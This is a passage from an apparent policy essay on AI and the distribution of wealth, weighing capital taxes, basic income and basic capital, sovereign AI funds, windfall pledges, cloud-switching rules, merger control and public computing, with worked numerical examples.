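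For robots that build robots, this is partly an engineering question. A group of machines that can make a full copy of itself in two years produces 50% of its own value each year, well above the 33% needed. If copying takes four years, it produces only 25%, which is too little. Nobody knows how long copying would take, since the group would have to include everything from mines to chip factories. Land and energy would eventually run short, but that could take a very long time, and a capital share of 70% would already be about twice the usual level.

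Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht answers a question about a world without useful human labour by analysing a world that still has it. Albrecht would reply that the economy has to pass through the second world first and may stay there for decades. He seems right, but the concern about inequality remains. The formula for growing shares only requires some owners' holdings to keep growing faster than others', which can happen while people still earn wages.

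### Who would bear a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that as long as labour still matters, workers would pay for much of that tax through lower wages.

Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government taxes capital income at 20%. Capital must then earn 6.25% before tax, so people save less and build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. If capital gets a third of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the capital stock eventually falls by 28% and wages fall by 11%. Workers lose about 7% of the economy's original output, while the tax raises only 6% of it, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

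Albrecht thinks AI would make this worse, because firms that can easily replace workers with machines respond more strongly to a change in the cost of machines. An agreement among all countries would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still respond by saving less.

The result depends on savers always requiring the same return. Some of the richest people might keep saving at a lower return, perhaps because they already have more than they can spend. They would then bear more of the tax themselves. The full fall in wages would also take years, because existing factories would remain after the tax began. And if machines replaced all labour, there would be no wages to reduce. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would still slow growth, but think limiting inequality is worth it.

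### Whether value moves to new owners

A share in a chip factory and a share in an office block may have very different futures, though all these arguments treat capital as one thing. If AI makes labour plentiful, value should move to whatever still limits production, such as chips, electricity or rare minerals. Fortunes built on other assets would shrink by comparison. Rich owners might also come into conflict, because retailers, advertisers and phone makers need millions of people with money to spend, while a company that sells chips to other AI companies may not. Cheap AI could even remove some advantages of wealth, for example by giving an ordinary person in court as much legal help as a large company has.

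This would break up some old fortunes, but chip factories and power stations are capital too, and people with money can buy them. An investor who owns a little of everything keeps roughly the same share of the total whichever assets win. The investors at risk are those with most of their wealth in one industry. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that investors need reliable information to keep their wealth through such a change. If reliable information became scarce, those who could afford the best analysis would probably do better.

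The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI will entrench those who already have power, because money will be able to buy the talent that newcomers now use to compete. So far the AI boom has both created new fortunes and enlarged old ones. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money than any start-up. Yet by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had models about as good as Google's, and Anthropic's co-founders had become multibillionaires. Amazon and Google also made large gains on their shares in Anthropic.

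The co-founders became rich because investors needed their skills. If AI could supply those skills, investors could keep the founders' share, and new people would lose one of the main ways to become very rich.

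## Measures that spread ownership, income or control

If large fortunes keep growing faster than small ones, a government can tax the owners and distribute the money, or it can give people shares in the companies. It can also change the rules of the market so that less of the value becomes profit.

### How much control people would get

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that would earn most income once machines do most work.

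| Scheme | What people get | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever rich owners give | The owners' goodwill |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | A state that keeps taxing the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services, paid for by shares the state owns | Whoever runs the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Companies and courts that respect small shareholders |
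| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment they can turn off or redirect | Owners who are free to use the switch |

The order is approximate. A democratic fund that voted its shares might give citizens more say than millions of small shareholders would have, especially if the small shareholders held non-voting shares, like Amazon's in Anthropic.

The argument for going beyond cash is that a basic income would last only as long as the state chose to pay it and could still make the owners fund it, and people could no longer put pressure on the state by striking. Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour is in little demand. But most voters have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves, so pensions may be safer than payments to a whole population without work.

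An off switch would let someone who owned a rack of chips shut it down, which today only the data centre's operator can do. The switches are meant to replace the strike. One household shutting down its rack would have about as little effect as one worker striking, so owners would have to act together. Trammell and Ho include the idea to show how far control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risk of building off switches into critical infrastructure.

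### Shares or cash

A basic income would let people buy capital if they want it, or spend the money on other needs, such as a new boiler. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to hand out capital instead. People may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from domination by the very rich. And a large fund can do things small investors can't, such as buying into private companies or casting millions of people's votes together.

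The last reason has the clearest evidence, since small investors missed most of Anthropic's growth. But it is a stronger argument for a fund than for individual shares.

The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. A 2025 tax law created "Trump Accounts", which give $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 7% a year, it would grow to about $3,400 by then. Some of the money is already invested in AI, because eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 share index, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

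Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening such accounts to more people and letting them hold stakes in AI companies directly. Trump administration officials have discussed putting AI shares into the accounts, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

### Taxes that would still raise money

Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI reduced wages, that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) works out which taxes could replace the lost revenue.

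Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax, for as long as people do most of the consuming. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth, because either way $100 buys only $80 of goods. The tax therefore still falls on owners of capital after wages have gone, without discouraging saving. It takes a larger share of poor households' income, because they spend more of it, but an equal payment to everyone would more than make up for this.

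A consumption tax raises little revenue if most income is never spent. An owner who earns $10 billion and spends $50 million pays the tax on only 0.5% of that income, and AI systems that reinvested everything would pay nothing. Governments would then have to tax capital itself, and Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the rate to deciding how much of a growing tree to harvest. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% of the AI's capital each year, the same as the rate at which people discount the future. If the capital grows 20% a year before tax and people are less willing to wait for the benefits, the best rate is about 11%. The 11% rate would raise more revenue than the 4% rate for roughly the first 13 years and less after that. The model assumes that a government could still collect taxes from AI systems that owned all the capital, which is far from certain.

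A tax's effect also depends on where it falls in the chain. In the support-ticket example, a tax on chips raises the host's cost c, and a tax on the tokens that the support firm buys raises its fee f. Both taxes discourage useful investment. A tax on what the final customer pays favours neither staff nor agents. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens only when consumers buy them, and mostly leave taxes on computing and robots for the later period. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) calls for serious study of such taxes, although they would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

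Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, meaning profits above what investors need to invest. One way is to let companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and a company buys $100 of chips. The deduction saves it $25 in tax, so the chips cost its owners $75. If the chips bring in $110 a year later and are then worthless, the company pays $27.50 in tax and keeps $82.50. The owners earn 10%, as they would without the tax, and the government gains only $2.50. If the chips bring in $200, the owners double their money, again as they would without the tax, and the government gains $25.

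The 2025 American tax law moved in this direction by making immediate deductions for equipment permanent. But companies can also deduct interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy for investments made with borrowed money. And a company with losses has no tax bill to reduce, so it has to wait to benefit from its deductions.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI have both suggested taxes on AI companies, but neither proposal is law. Amodei suggested funding a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). OpenAI has proposed higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, The Decoder reports.

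### Companies that can move their profits

If a country taxes AI profits on its own, companies may shift those profits elsewhere. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion of profit from British customers, but its British branch pays $9 billion to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for the right to use the model. Britain can then tax only $1 billion. The tax scholar David Gamage, whose ideas appear in Anthropic's 2025 paper, would treat the whole group as one company and divide its worldwide profit according to where its customers are. If the group made $100 billion of profit worldwide and a tenth of its sales were in Britain, Britain could tax $10 billion, wherever the company booked it.

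Customers are much harder to move than a licence. Data centres fall in between, because a company can't move an existing one but can build the next one abroad.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle to taxing AI companies than accounting is. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026 the countries behind a 15% global minimum tax on companies agreed to exempt groups based in the United States, which include most of the leading AI developers, from its main rules.

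Owning shares partly avoids the problem. As Trammell and Ho point out, a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves.

### Promises to share extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustration, a company would give away 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. At today's world output of about $130 trillion, a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would give away about $52 billion. Nvidia, with an operating profit of about $130 billion, would be right at the 0.1% threshold and owe nothing.

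Such a promise costs a company almost nothing while profits like these are unlikely, so it might agree now to something it would later refuse. But if the promise became expensive, the company would have the motive and the money to get out of it, perhaps by moving its profits to a business that hadn't signed.

No leading developer is known to have adopted the clause. The closest thing to it was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI removed while it was still losing money. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity. Charities would receive something even if Anthropic's profits are ordinary, but the pledge doesn't bind its other shareholders.

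### Stakes that governments already hold

The US government has put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals for shares or similar rights in companies, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The largest, a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, cost $8.9 billion and was worth $42 billion by July 2026, or about $124 for each American.

Income from government shareholdings goes back to the government rather than to individual Americans, with no particular use set in advance, as Fortune (2026) notes. The Intel stake gives the government little control because it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Congress hasn't passed a general law for holdings like these. The administration relied on powers such as the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, and turned government loans into shares, according to the American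 Action Forum.

Other governments invest in AI directly. The Congressional Research Service reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, and that Chinese state funds often get some decision-making rights with their investments. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes going further with a National AI Dividend Fund.

### Proposals for an American AI fund

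OpenAI proposed a fund in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI, including people who own no shares, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. By July the company was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its own shares, and it suggested that other leading developers do the same. That 5% was worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), and an agreement on this scale would probably need an act of Congress. The model is Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

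Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June. His bill would require AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially more than $1,000 per person, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Companies that also had other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill is unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, as Roll Call (2026) notes. If it did pass, companies might challenge it as unconstitutional.

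The 5% payment may be hard to keep up. Companies that reinvest everything pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would have half of them left after about 14 years.

The bill could also discourage investment, because every new company that grew large enough would face the tax once. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $2 billion. Investors' expected return is $200 million, but it falls to $100 million if they must give up half of the company when it succeeds, which leaves them no reward for the risk. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a surprise levy on existing wealth does little economic harm in theory. In practice, investors would worry that another levy would follow.

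Critics quoted by The Center Square expect such a law to drive AI companies abroad. The bill addresses this by taxing a company that moves if it is still managed from the United States or keeps mostly the same shareholders. That would probably keep existing companies from leaving, but it would do less to stop founders from starting new ones in other countries.

### Governments as part-owners

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to help it grow, as Axios notes in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It also has a reason never to let the company fail, which is Kimball's objection in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026). Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

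Part of this conflict exists already, because the government takes up to 21% of a company's profit in tax. A 10% stake would increase the government's interest in that profit. The Sanders bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, although Congress could still pay for a bailout with other money.

In a post for the LPE Project, the academics who devised the stock tax argue that it would give the public revenue and a voice inside the companies. They warn that the alternative may be corrupt backroom deals. Experience so far gives some support to both sides. Roytburg found that the government publishes no single list of its holdings, and that accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares months after the government's stake had pushed up the price. No one has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets. When the government bought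 into banks in 2008, by contrast, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. A law could require the same for AI stakes.

### A public fund with a tenth of the AI companies

If a fund owned 10% of every AI company and paid its whole share of their profits equally to 340 million Americans, the payments, ignoring tax, would be as follows.

| AI companies' combined yearly profit | Fund's share | Payment per person |
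|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $29 |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $147 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $294 |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $1,471 |

These payments require companies to pay out everything they earn, which fast-growing ones don't do. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic told investors to expect an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter of 2026. A tenth of that is 16 cents per American.

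If competition lowered prices enough to cut the companies' combined profit from $1 trillion to $100 billion, each person's payment would fall by $265. But customers would save $900 billion, or $2,647 per person if they were all American. Every dollar that moves from profits to lower prices costs the fund 10 cents and saves customers a dollar. Anyone who got more than a tenth of the average saving would therefore be better off, while someone too poor to buy much could lose.

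The fund looks better if many customers are abroad, because it collects a share of the profits from those customers, whereas the savings from lower prices would go to them. If half the savings went abroad, Americans would save an average of $1,324 each. That is still five times what they would lose from a 10% fund, but almost exactly what they would lose from one that owned 50%. A large enough public stake can give a country a reason to want its AI companies to charge high prices. Even with a small stake, a fund manager who is paid according to returns would rather the companies didn't compete.

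Deployers such as shops and support firms might also keep the savings from lower fees. This fund would then get none of those savings, while a fund that owned a tenth of all companies would get some.

### Making it easier to leave a host

For most people, keeping prices down may therefore be worth more than owning a small share of the profits. Weakening lock-in is one way to keep prices down, because it limits the host's fee f.

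The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud service on no more than two months' notice. The provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, and from January 2027 it may not charge a fee for switching. A customer can take its data in a form that other software can read, but the provider may keep its own trade secrets. Many hosted agents probably count as cloud services under this law.

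Exporting data reduces lock-in only slightly. In the earlier example, lock-in let the host charge the support firm an extra 50 cents a ticket. If the firm could move the agent's memory and document indexes for free, the host could still charge an extra 45 cents. If common standards also halved the cost of replacing procedures, connections and tests, the extra charge would fall to about 33 cents.

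Some standards have appeared without a law requiring them. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data, and many of the company's competitors adopted it. A shop that connects its order system this way can use the same connection with another host's agent, but it still has to test whether that agent handles refunds properly.

Interoperability rules can also stop the owner of a popular platform from shutting out other companies' agents. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. A month later the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. These cases affect which companies can reach the final customer. Opening phones and accounts to more agents also creates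 more ways for a malicious one to get in, so the rules need security exceptions, which a platform owner can use as an excuse to shut out rivals.

### Merger control

Merger control preserves the number of companies competing at each link of the chain, but it may not affect prices until very late in a series of mergers. In the support-ticket example, only the merger that left a single host would raise the fee. In real markets, earlier mergers can also raise prices, so authorities usually become concerned well before one company is left.

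When a host buys a deployer, the number of hosts stays the same, but the deployer's choice of models can narrow, as happened to Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

Companies can also get much of what a merger offers without buying another company. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, but took no stake in the company. Britain's competition authority looked at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024 and decided that neither qualified as a merger it could review in full. Rules that cover only purchases of whole companies, or of large voting stakes, will miss many important AI deals.

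### Public computing power

A government can buy chips and let researchers and start-ups use them. This helps at the start of the chain, where the cost of computing keeps new developers out. It does little for a business such as a shoe shop, which needs to use an agent rather than train a model.

Existing public systems are small compared with those of the leading developers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The EU announced plans in 2025 for up to five sites with around 100,000 chips each. All five together would have perhaps a third of the computing power OpenAI already had. California's SB 53, also from 2025, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

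Systems of this size can't support a frontier developer, but they can let university researchers study models without a company's permission, which would address Konwinski's complaint about a closed frontier. Governments also depend on the same chip suppliers as private buyers, so a government that buys scarce chips pays Nvidia and TSMC and may leave fewer chips for everyone else.

### A shared model for middle powers

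Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle powers, including European countries, to spend public money on an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. European companies could then use AI without fearing that a foreign supplier would ration it or lock them in. That fear has some basis, given the American order that led Anthropic to pause Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Like other open-weight models, a shared model would limit the fee f even for customers who never used it. In the earlier example of difficult insurance disputes, the frontier host could charge up to $2.16 a case because the open-weight agent resolved only 20% of them. If a shared model could resolve 60%, the limit would fall to 96 cents. But if free models from China could already resolve 60%, the shared model would lower the limit only if it did better.

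Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the coalition could afford this, although Meta and xAI have found it hard to keep up with the frontier even with enormous resources. Z.ai's comparatively small research budget suggests they may be right, but the coalition might not save as much if the leaders manage to stop it from learning from their models.

Two readers objected in the comments. One, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a European "CERN for AI", argued that open models were falling further behind and that Europe should build more computing power instead. The other asked why Europe should pay to enter a business that the essay expects to be unprofitable, when European companies could use the cheap models that business produces.

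The second objection is right as long as the frontier stays competitive and open to foreigners. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want the model mainly as insurance in case it doesn't. The coalition would have to start paying years before it knew whether it needed the model, because no one can train a good model quickly after a supplier cuts them off.
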